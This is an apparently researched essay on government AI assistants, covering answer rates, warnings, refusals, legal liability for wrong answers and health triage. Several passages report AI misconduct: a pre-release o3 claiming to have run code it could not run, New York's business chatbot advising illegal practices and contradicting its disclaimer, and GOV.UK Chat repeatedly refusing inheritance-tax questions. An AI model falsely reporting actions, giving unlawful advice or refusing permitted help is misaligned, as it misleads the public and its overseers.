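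In the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, some people got no answer because of how they had worded their questions, which the chatbot could not answer with confidence. The Government Digital Service (GDS) then let the chatbot ask clarifying questions. By March 2026, it gave an answer to 88% of questions within its remit. GDS does not give the earlier rate, so it is unclear how much the clarifying questions helped.

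The answer rate is most useful alongside accuracy. If GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy covers only the questions it answers, then 100 questions within its remit produce about 79 accurate answers, 9 flawed ones and 12 with no answer. An agency can raise the answer rate by letting the assistant guess more, or raise accuracy by making it decline more, so it should publish both figures. It should also say which questions it counts as within the remit, because a narrower remit makes the answer rate look better too.

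Clarifying questions have a drawback that neither figure reflects. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each response. Everyone saw three responses, two of which broke a requirement the person could see. One, for example, proposed waiting two weeks for a door lock that had to be in place within a week.

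People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and they accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of faulty responses when the mistake was in a part of the plan the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

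People seem to take a question as a sign that the assistant has checked the matter. If GOV.UK Chat asks the new mother whether she is self-employed, she may be less likely to notice that the answer omits another condition. In real use, a good question should also make the answer more accurate. The experiment left out this benefit by planting the same number of mistakes in both groups. GDS should still measure whether people open the links less often after a clarifying question. The assistant could also say what it has not asked, for example: "This is the rule for self-employed people. It also depends on how long you have worked, which I haven't asked about."

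### When is a guess good enough?

If no question can close the gap, the assistant has to answer or refer the person elsewhere. Let *p* be the chance that its answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer, *c* the harm of a wrong one and *h* the cost of a referral. (In the earlier rule for handovers, *h* stood for harm.) Answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and referring is worth −*h*. The assistant should therefore answer when

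*p* > (*c* − *h*) / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose the benefit of a right answer, *b*, is 1 and the harm of referring someone to staff, *h*, is 0.5. If *c* is the harm of a wrong answer, the assistant should answer when its chance of being right is above (*c* − *h*)/(*b* + *c*). A wrong answer about which day the council collects the bins does little harm, so let *c* be 1. The threshold is then 0.5/2, or 25%. A wrong answer about whether someone is eligible for a benefit could cost them months of payments, so let *c* be 20. The threshold is then 19.5/21, or about 93%. An assistant that is right 90% of the time on both subjects should answer the question about bins and refer the one about eligibility.

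The threshold for bin-day answers is low enough to allow an answer that is probably wrong because it counts a referral as a pure loss. If staff would reliably give the right answer, the person gains 1 from a referral and loses 0.5 in time and trouble, so *h* becomes −0.5 and the thresholds rise to 75% and 98%. An agency with a bad phone line can therefore use the formula to justify more guessing. The agency also picks the numbers, even though it pays for the staff who handle referrals and the public bears most of the harm from wrong answers.

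The rule depends above all on a reliable estimate of *p*. Suppose the assistant estimates a 95% chance of being right about eligibility, but the true chance is 85%. It will answer, and the average result will be 0.85 − 0.15 × 20 = −2.15, more than four times as bad as the −0.5 for a referral. The same overconfidence about bin days would do no damage, because both figures are far above the threshold there. A good estimate therefore matters most where mistakes do serious harm.

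The CitizenQuery results give little reason to rely on a model's estimate of whether its answers are correct. An agency would do better to start with the assistant's accuracy in tests. If experts marked 200 answers about housing benefit and found 170 correct, the agency would start with an 85% chance that an answer on that subject is correct. It can then lower that estimate for questions that resemble those the assistant has answered wrongly, or for which the search found no closely matching page.

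The assistant can use the same arithmetic to decide when to ask a clarifying question. If *p* is 80% on the eligibility question, answering is worth −3.2 and referring is worth −0.5. If asking one question raises *p* to 95% and subtracts 0.1 for the user's effort, asking and then answering is worth −0.15, which is better than answering immediately or referring.

### Warnings that people stop reading

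An agency that finds this too difficult may put the same warning on every answer, but most people already know that AI can make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults by Google and the Ad Council, a non-profit that runs public-information campaigns. In May 2025, 70% of respondents thought that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. They also marked phrases from sample notices as helpful or unhelpful. "Verify the results" got four helpful marks for every unhelpful one, while a reminder that AI can make mistakes got only one and a half. Several people wanted to know how to check.

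People may like a notice without acting on it, but the evidence on behaviour supports the same conclusion. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies relevant to assistants that speak for an organisation, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors, though few studies have tested them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that a standard disclaimer makes a system look honest, and so more trustworthy. One participant in *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings that appear during a conversation, wrote, "I wish this would highlight what part is a hallucination."

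GOV.UK Chat's reminder to check the linked pages is better than a statement that AI makes mistakes. It would be better still if it specified what the new mother should check, such as "The deadline is different if you adopted. See the section on adoption."

A confidence label may not help people much, even though it looks more precise than a warning. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied what the chatbot indicated about its confidence and sources. People rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked low-confidence 3.62. The label had much the same effect whether the answer was right or wrong, so a badly calibrated label would make people doubt good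 answers too.

Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. But trust fell further among those who had seen a high-confidence indicator (by 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.41). An agency may therefore lose more trust if its assistant sounds sure before people learn whether the answer is correct.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 and found that they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. An agency can avoid much of this confusion by stating in words which part of the answer is uncertain.

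### Refusals that leave people with nothing

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 Americans each rated 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. They were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers satisfied them more than refusals did, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. An agency that adjusts its assistant to maximise satisfaction scores could therefore teach it to guess.

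Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare. When the system refused 2 of the 18 questions, a short reason, such as that it had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused 4, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of questions within its remit unanswered, close to the lower refusal rate of 11%. This suggests GDS would gain from explaining each refusal, but might gain less if refusals became more common.

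Refusals did not lower people's overall rating of the system, which should reassure a cautious agency. But they also did not make its other answers seem more accurate. An assistant is more trustworthy if it declines hard questions it would have got wrong, but users may not recognize this. The agency has to accept that or find another way to show that the answers the assistant does give are reliable.

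The participants had nothing at stake, and the refusals did not direct them to other help. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people responded better to refusals that gave more information or redirected them. A public-service assistant can usually do this, because it can identify the responsible office even when it cannot find the rule. It could answer the question about gifts from abroad by saying, "I can't find any guidance on regular gifts from relatives. This page lists the income that does count, and the benefit office can tell you about your own case." It should then offer to pass her question to that office, so she does not have to start again.

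## What may the assistant promise, and can people rely on it?

An assistant may promise more than its agency will honour. It may state a conditional rule as if it were settled. "You won't pay tax on that" can be wrong for the person asking even if it is true of most people who ask. Saying "you will qualify" goes further, because it promises a decision by an official who has not seen the evidence and may have discretion. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, quote an American official whose agency's chatbot gives people the eligibility criteria but never tells them that they are eligible. That is a good rule for any assistant that cannot see a person's file.

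An assistant that acts for people can also report actions it never took. A language model writes a plausible next sentence, and after "please send my claim" a plausible sentence is "I've sent it", whether or not the agency's system received anything. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often generated claims to users that it had run code, although it had no tool for doing so. This mistake is especially hard to catch in a public service because only the agency's records show whether a claim arrived, whereas a person can check a wrong rule against a web page.

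The agency can prevent most of these false reports by having its software, instead of the model, write the confirmation. When the claims system stores a claim, it can issue a reference number, and the software can then show a fixed message with the number, the date and a copy of what it sent. If no number comes back, the software should show a fixed message that nothing has gone through. The wording also has to distinguish receipt from approval. For example, the message should use "We have received your claim" instead of "your claim is all set", which people may take to mean that the claim was approved.

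A public institution can overpromise before anyone opens the chat, in publicity that people usually see before the caveats. In December 2021 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told Twitter users with tax law questions that its Interactive Tax Assistant "has answers". The British government has called GOV.UK Chat "the most comprehensive government-built chat tool in the world".

### Complex law in simple words

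Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two American law professors, use the word "simplexity" for presenting complex law as if it were simple, without saying what has been left out. The complicated provisions are hidden from the reader but stay in force, whereas a legislature that simplifies the law removes them. In *Simplexity* (2025), Blank and Osofsky call this a central feature of automated legal guidance.

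Much of Blank and Osofsky's evidence comes from the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, a scripted tool that asks set questions and displays a page headed "Answers". It grew out of a system that the IRS built in 2008 to stop its phone staff from giving conflicting replies. The public version had more than five million visits in 2020. The tool handles questions about filing deadlines well, but Blank and Osofsky found problems when a question was even slightly more complex.

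One of their examples is a car salesman who wants to know whether he can deduct the cost of an MBA. He answers a few yes-or-no questions, and the tool tells him that he can. The IRS has often challenged such deductions, and courts have ruled both ways. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses a similar case in which the tool's answer ends with a remark that employees can no longer deduct education expenses, which reverses the answer for anyone who is an employee.

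The tool can also be too strict. A student wins a swimming scholarship, and the university's letter requires her to stay fit for competitions and perhaps to help with fundraising. Her parents use the tool to find out whether the money is taxable. One question is how much of it was payment for services she had to perform. They select "All", and the result is that the scholarship is taxable. But under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the university would keep paying a student who could not compete, and the tool has no question about that. Cauble points out that "payment for services" looks like ordinary English, but whether the scholarship fits that description is a legal question, which the parents have to answer themselves.

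Blank and Osofsky interviewed officials at the agencies with the most developed tools and found little concern about such cases. Officials had tested their tools on users and concluded that people do not read long answers. They also trusted the vetting process. "None of the content itself could ever be inaccurate," one said, because the agency had approved all of it.

Emma, the American immigration service's chatbot, shows why approval is not enough. Blank and Osofsky asked it whether a permanent resident could leave the country for eight months. Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent residence. That is correct, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. A lawyer would probably have asked whether the resident hoped to become a citizen. The warning was on a web page reachable only through a link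 about something else.

Blank and Osofsky argue that simplexity does most harm to people without advisers. A good tax lawyer can take a client through the statute, the exceptions and the conflicting court cases, but someone without a lawyer has only the free explanation, which in practice becomes the law for her. If it is too strict, as it may have been for the swimmer, she pays tax she does not owe, and an auditor is unlikely to point this out. If it is too generous, the IRS can demand the tax later and add a penalty. One defence against penalties requires a "reasonable basis" in a listed legal source, and the assistant's answers are not on the list. A richer taxpayer can buy a written legal opinion as protection.

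Some of the evidence that Cauble collects suggests that over-generous answers put people with lower incomes at greater risk. In a 2021 IRS survey, they were more likely to say that they trusted the agency to help them understand their obligations. For 2017, the IRS audited 1% of returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and 0.3% of other returns. People who claim the credit are therefore more likely to be audited after relying on an over-generous answer.

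But paid tax preparers do not always consult the statute. When Cauble asked 143 of them what they would consult about a client's question, 85 named the IRS website or other informal IRS guidance. Without the assistant, people may also get no answer at all, since IRS staff answered only 11% of the calls they received in 2021. The argument from inequality is a strong reason to show people the exceptions, but a much weaker reason to take the tool away.

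Agencies often defend an assistant by saying that it matches their publications. Cauble tested whether people reach the same conclusion from both. In one scenario, a man with breathing difficulties leaves his city on his doctor's advice because of wildfire smoke, and wonders whether he can deduct the cost of the trip. Of the 176 people who read the IRS publication, 77% concluded that he could not, compared with 53% of the 174 who went through the assistant's questions. The publication warns that a doctor's advice is not always sufficient, while the assistant shows that warning only to people who answer "yes" to an earlier question. The law on such a trip is unsettled, so we can't tell from the survey which group was closer to the truth, but people can clearly come away with different beliefs about the same rules depending on which of them they see.

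### A house for a sister

GOV.UK Chat composes its answers, so it doesn't follow a fixed tree of questions that could hide an exception. It can still produce simplexity, which means presenting complex law as if it were simple. According to Tax Adviser, it draws on general GOV.UK guidance and not on the tax authority's detailed manuals. Whoever wrote a page has already simplified the law, and the model may simplify it further when it shortens the page.

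In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British tax charity, asked the chatbot common tax questions, including whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot said none would be. But British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value.

Suppose a man bought a flat for £150,000, has always let it out, and gives it to his sister when it is worth £250,000. After the annual exemption of £3,000, he has a taxable gain of £97,000. At the higher rate of 24% he owes £23,280, even though he received no money for the flat. He normally has 60 days to report the gain and pay. If the flat had always been his only home, he would usually owe nothing. The right answer depends on how he used the flat, which the chatbot could have asked about or stated as a condition.

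In the second question, someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to return their winter fuel payment, which the tax authority recovers from pensioners whose total taxable income is above £35,000. The chatbot replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." It then suggested checking whether the person's income was over the threshold, and linked to the right page. But a pensioner who also earned £3,000 from a part-time job would be over the limit, and might well have read only the first sentence of the reply.

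A better answer would put the condition first:

"You keep the payment if your total taxable income for the year is £35,000 or less. Your pension uses up £33,000 of that. If you have more than £2,000 of other taxable income, such as wages or another pension, you will have to pay it back."

This is hardly longer, and it is safe for someone who reads only the first sentence. If people don't read to the end, as the American officials believe, that is a reason to put the condition earlier rather than drop it. An agency can test the opening sentence by showing people only that sentence and asking what they would do.

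The chatbot can answer in this way. When the charity asked whether £5,000 in bank interest meant filing a tax return, the chatbot gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, explained that other circumstances might still require a return, and encouraged the user to check. The charity thought this answer comprehensive. It asked far fewer questions than the government's testers did, so its trial shows what kinds of mistake the chatbot makes but not how often it makes them. The charity's own account is fuller than its article in Tax Adviser.

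### New York's chatbot for businesses

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023 as part of its MyCity web portal. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised in a press release that it would provide "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024, the news sites The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. It said businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

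The page already carried a note that the bot might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city then labelled the bot a beta product, told visitors to double-check its answers, and warned them not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

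The city could have fixed that contradiction by putting the same limits into the bot's instructions and testing the bot. The other problem was harder to fix, because the city had built the bot to tell business owners what the rules were. A shopkeeper who asks whether she must accept cash is trying to obey the law, and if she may not use the answer for that, it is hard to see what she may use it for.

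Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and promised improvements. The city corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would take. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and cited it as an example of waste, at a cost of around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by then visitors had to accept the bot's limitations before using it. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended.

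Neither article mentions any attempt to tell past users which answers had been wrong. A restaurant owner who took a cut of the tips in 2024 may still be doing so. A law the city council passed in 2025 requires a new office to review agencies' algorithms and set up a process for complaints and corrective action. The office was due by June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

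### Who bears the loss?

At a panel in March 2024, before the bot's errors became public, the city's commissioner for small businesses mentioned a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information. "That can't happen to government," he said. He meant that a government must not lose people's trust in that way. He probably wasn't thinking about liability, but a government is less likely than an airline to have to pay when its chatbot is wrong.

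After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, even if they had already travelled. The airline's web page on bereavement travel, which the chatbot linked to, excluded applications made after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, and Air Canada refused the application. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

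The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of reasonable care because they had a commercial relationship. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page. A benefit office has no commercial relationship with a claimant, so its lawyers could argue that the case does not apply. A small-claims decision also does not bind other courts. Nothing in the decision suggests that the chatbot carried a disclaimer.

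Charles Richmond had retired from a welding job with the US Navy because of poor eyesight. He drew a disability pension and drove a school bus. When he was offered overtime, he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. The office told him about a rule that Congress had since changed. He took the work and lost six months of pension payments, worth almost $4,000. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990) the Supreme Court refused to restore them, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only where Congress has authorised them, and the statute did not entitle him to the money. The court left open whether officials' statements could ever bind the government, but its decision leaves very little chance of success for someone who relies on such statements to claim money.

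English law gives more protection, because a public body may have to honour an expectation it created if its promise was clear, unambiguous and without relevant qualification, and if breaking it would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. The consumer organisation Which? applied the tax authority's version of this test to GOV.UK Chat. The authority considers whether its advice was clear and unconditional, whether the advice influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would end up worse off. If the chatbot made a mistake, the taxpayer would still owe the tax, and Which? concluded that the mistake would probably not get a penalty cancelled, because the app repeatedly tells people to check the official guidance and links to it.

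Linking to the correct page did not protect Air Canada from liability, but it would probably protect the British tax authority. An answer from an official source also protects the user less than she might expect. In the new mother's case, the tax authority, which pays Child Benefit, could further argue that it promised nothing because the words would have come from the Government Digital Service (GDS).

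German social law would suit her best. Under a court-developed doctrine, the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch* (roughly, a claim to be restored), a person who loses a benefit because an office advised her wrongly can ask the office to put her in the position she would have been in with correct advice. She does not have to prove that anyone was negligent. If she missed a deadline because of the advice, the office can treat her application as if it had arrived on time. But it can't give her a benefit if she never met the other conditions. German courts have tied the claim mainly to individual advice, so an office might reply that its chatbot only gives general information, as a leaflet does. That reply would become weaker as the assistant asked more about her circumstances.

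Finland's proposed law on automated advice would not change the rules on compensation. According to the Finnish Government, a public body must pay for harm it causes by mistake while exercising public authority, unless it met the standards reasonably expected for the task. The 1974 liability act's drafters thought this limit on liability was especially important for advice.

The bigger obstacle is that wrong advice usually costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property. Finnish law compensates such purely economic loss only if it arose in the exercise of public authority or if there are especially weighty reasons. In 1989 and 2022, Finland's Supreme Court held that advice counted as exercising public authority, but in 2009 it held that it did not. The government adds that if a chatbot's advice did count, it would probably also be an automated decision of the kind that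 data protection law forbids. A claimant who argued that it counted would therefore probably be arguing that the agency had acted unlawfully by using the chatbot this way.

In 2023 a working group at the Ministry of Justice proposed making public bodies liable for economic loss from incorrect information they give. The government preferred not to change the rule for automated advice alone. It argued that such a change would fragment the law on damages and would not help spread the use of AI in government. The first argument is fair, but the second matters to the agencies rather than to the people they advise.

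### Inviting reliance and withdrawing it

An agency that puts its crest on an assistant invites people to rely on the answers, then withdraws that invitation in the disclaimer. The Government Digital Service does both in its launch announcement. It describes a tool "firmly rooted in the principles of clarity, accuracy and trust" that spares people from searching 80,000 pages of guidance, but lists among the safeguards that the chatbot does not attempt to provide advice.

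The officials whom Blank and Osofsky interviewed denied that the tension existed. Some thought that users did not rely on the tools, because the tools only repeated information from the website and anyone who wanted to take a legal position would have to file a form. All of them agreed that users could not rely on the tools in law, which means that nobody can hold the agency to an answer. People may still act on the answers, and the IRS is unlikely to have wanted millions of visits to a tool that nobody acted on. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a set of recommendations from the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, warns that guidance which looks personal may lead people to rely on it unduly.

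A disclaimer is justified when it tells people what to check. No agency can guarantee every generated sentence, and an assistant that is right nine times out of ten would be less honest without a disclaimer. But "Do not use these responses as legal advice" gives a shopkeeper nothing to do except hire a lawyer, and its main effect is that she, rather than the city, bears the loss when an answer is wrong. An agency could test each warning by asking whether a person who obeyed it would still get any use from the assistant.

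If the law stays as it is, Blank and Osofsky want agencies to have the tool tell users plainly that they cannot hold the agency to its answers in a later dispute. This would at least be more honest, but it might also scare people away from correct answers, and those with no adviser would have nowhere else to go. A warning is therefore not enough, and the agency should bear some of the loss when an answer is wrong.

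### What could an agency honour?

The cheapest remedy is to cancel penalties for people who can show that they relied on the assistant. The IRS's internal manual already allows this when staff give wrong advice orally. Blank and Osofsky would extend it to automated tools, provided that the reliance was reasonable, so that someone who typed in false facts to get a convenient answer would gain nothing. Suppose a woman deducts $10,000 on the assistant's advice and pays tax at 22%. If the IRS later rejects the deduction, she owes $2,200, interest, and a penalty that is commonly 20% of the unpaid tax, or $440. Relief saves her the $440, but she still pays the tax that the law required, so nobody else subsidises her.

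If she spent the money only because of the answer, as the salesman might with his MBA, she is still much worse off. Cauble considers it untenable to let people pay less tax than they owe because of informal guidance, but finds it unsatisfying to offer nothing to those who acted in good faith. Good faith is also hard to verify. In one of Blank and Osofsky's earlier examples, the assistant stated without qualification that artificial teeth were deductible, although the law excludes purely cosmetic work. An aspiring model who deducts a new set might honestly believe the answer or might suspect that it was not meant for her, and an auditor could rarely tell which.

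Penalty relief doesn't help people who claimed too little. The swimmer's parents overpaid, and American courts have refused to extend the deadline for correcting a return when an official had misinformed the taxpayer. The new mother also faces a time limit, since Britain normally backdates Child Benefit by only three months and she discovered the mistake after a year. The German remedy is better for these cases. The agency would treat the claim as if it had arrived on the day of the misleading answer. The mother would receive only what she would have received with correct advice, so the objection about giving people more than the law allows is much weaker than it was against Richmond, who had earned too much to qualify.

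Both remedies depend on proof of what the assistant said. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group advises GOV.UK Chat's users to take screenshots. According to Which?, the app keeps a person's conversations for 90 days, while the government keeps the logs for 12 months. A tax inquiry can easily begin after both periods have ended. Finnish law requires agencies to let people save the conversation. The IRS tool offered no downloadable record until 2022, and none of the agencies that Blank and Osofsky studied published an archive of old answers. Such an archive would work for a scripted tool, which gives everyone the same answers, but the transcript may be the only evidence of a generated answer. The agency should therefore date the transcript, give the user a copy without being asked, and keep its own for as long as a dispute could arise.

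An agency could go further and stand by some answers completely. Blank and Osofsky would bind it to statements that are the same for every user, but not to those that depend on what the user types, as long as the statement does not conflict with the law itself. This would help where the law is unsettled and the agency has chosen a reading, but not where the assistant had told someone something plainly false. Cauble questions the distinction between the two kinds of statement. The IRS tool gives fixed replies to fixed questions, so its designers can foresee every combination, and the result is closer to a publication. The agency is unable to predict an answer only when the assistant generates it.

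The IRS already gives binding answers through letter rulings. A taxpayer who is unsure about a planned transaction can pay a fee, describe all the relevant facts and ask for a ruling. If she has left nothing out and then does what she described, she can generally rely on it. This works because an official sees the whole case and can notice what is unusual about it.

An assistant could offer something similar for narrow questions. Staff would write the answers to, say, two hundred questions about a date, a form or an address, and the assistant would deliver them word for word with a label such as "You can rely on this answer until 5 April". If one of these answers gave the wrong deadline, the agency would accept the late form. Questions that require a legal judgement, as "payment for services" did, would stay off the list. For those, the assistant could collect the facts and send them to an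 official for a signed reply. The label would also help people understand the assistant's other answers, because they could see which answers the agency was prepared to stand behind.

### Would agencies say less?

In *Richmond*, the Supreme Court raised the main objection to letting people rely on official advice. The Court argued that if the government had to pay for its employees' mistakes, it would give out less information and control it more strictly, which would most hurt people who could not afford private advice. Blank and Osofsky want to help the same people by letting them rely more on official advice, but they disagree with the Court about what agencies would do if wrong answers cost them money.

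Agencies already limit what their assistants say for reasons other than liability. New York seems to have narrowed its bot after bad publicity, without a court order. GOV.UK Chat refused three times to tell a Which? reporter how to reduce inheritance tax, and refused again after she rephrased the question. Liability might add to this caution, but it might also persuade agencies to spend more on testing, because at present they save money by automating answers while other people bear the consequences of many of the errors.

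Compensating people for wrong answers need not cost much. Suppose an assistant answers a million questions a year, 10% of the answers are flawed, and one flawed answer in 500 costs somebody £500. Then 200 people lose £100,000 between them, or ten pence per question. These figures are invented, and a single capital gains tax bill could be many times bigger than £500. But if the institution refuses compensation, the people who were misled bear the loss, even though they did not choose the model or write its instructions.

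In Germany, people have a legal right to advice from social benefit offices, so an office cannot avoid claims by refusing to give advice. A similar duty could keep other agencies from withholding advice. An agency could still switch off its assistant if the claims became too expensive, but its staff would then have to give the advice.

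## What does health advice demand of the assistant?

Five days after giving birth, a woman gets a bad headache and asks a health service's assistant what she can take for it. She mentions that she has hardly slept, but not the birth or the spots in front of her eyes, because she doesn't know they matter. A severe headache with disturbed vision in the weeks after a birth can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a disorder involving high blood pressure that can cause seizures and strokes. If the assistant answers her question by simply recommending paracetamol and an early night, it puts her life at risk.

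An agency that misleads a parent about Child Benefit can pay her the money later, but health advice that delays treatment for a stroke can cause permanent damage. An assistant that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would also do harm, because it would frighten people, fill emergency departments and teach its users to ignore its warnings.

Triage means judging how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ways it can go wrong. Under-triage treats an urgent condition as less urgent than it is. For example, Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that OpenAI's health chatbot told people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48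 hours. Over-triage sends people to a higher level of care than they need, as when a tool tells a man with a cold to go to an emergency department.

### What public services run now

The NHS App, for patients in England, separates triage from other help. According to the NHS, patients can check their symptoms through NHS 111 online, the scripted service described earlier, and can separately look up conditions in an A to Z or find local services. The NHS reports that people also book or cancel more than 400,000 GP appointments a month in the app. The A to Z gives only general information and booking only arranges a time, so neither judges how urgent a person's symptoms are.

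A new tool in the app will do more of this in one place. It is called My NHS GP, according to Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*. It chooses questions based on the patient's earlier replies, then directs the patient to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care advice, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. NHS England expects it to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all the app's users by April 2028, according to its July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*.

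In a trial of the tool at one Sussex practice, 29% fewer people queued on the phone, and patients stayed as satisfied as before. NHS England published no figure for how often the tool misjudged urgency. The public needs that figure before 2028, because a tool that wrongly told people to stay at home would also shorten the phone queue.

A government-owned company and a medical publisher make the rule-based symptom checker in Omaolo, Finland's national service. The checker is certified in the EU as a medical device. During the second wave of the pandemic, people completed about 1.72 million of its COVID-19 questionnaires, and it directed users to emergency care in about 15% of cases, according to *Use and Users of the Web-Based Omaolo Covid-19 Symptom Self-Assesment Tool* (2021). Rwanda's babyl service carried out nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023.

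Patients' requests do not always fit these categories. Someone who asks to renew a prescription may have a new symptom that the medicine caused. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents that handle such requests, and found that the agents often processed requests without asking any clinical questions, even when the patient took a complicated mix of medicines. Agents triaged well in 32% to 88% of cases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 95% of the workflow checks but only 36% of the triage checks, fewer than a smaller Gemini model. An agency therefore can't assume that a model that books well will recognize an emergency, and a booking assistant should at least ask whether anything has changed or got worse.

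### What people did with the models' help

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues; preprint 2025, *Nature Medicine* February 2026) tested what happens when ordinary people ask a language model about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

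The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 British adults and asked them what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models had the full scenarios, they did well at naming conditions and less well at judging urgency. They named a relevant condition much less often in conversation with people.

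| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a person | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people themselves did worse still, with a relevant condition appearing in no more than 34.5% of responses in any group using a model. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the figure for the control group, which had no model, as 47%. At most 44.2% of responses in any model group gave the right course of action, about the same as in the control group. People with and without a model tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

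Information was lost in both directions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out important facts. Only 7 of those 16 people added further symptoms later. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. One person explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

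The models also gave contradictory advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

An agency could easily miss this in testing. Models that scored above 80% on medical exam questions sometimes left their users with scores below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, more often than real people did, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people found hard.

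The participants were not ill or frightened, and they read a description of symptoms that real patients have to notice for themselves. The conversation between participants and models was the main problem in naming conditions. Urgency matters more to a triage service, and the models alone judged it correctly only 56.3% of the time, so many people would have received the wrong advice even with perfect communication.

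### Do stronger models change the result?

All three models date from 2024, and today's are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether the people using them would benefit. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the strongest models of late 2026. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* reports that a Chinese trial comparing DeepSeek with a search engine enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. The trial's results do not seem to be public.

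*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, reports a smaller German experiment with a similar result to Bean's. People judged urgency correctly 54.8% of the time before using a language model and 54.2% afterwards, while a good symptom checker raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. This is encouraging for services like Omaolo, which ask the questions and give one recommendation instead of leaving people to run the conversation.

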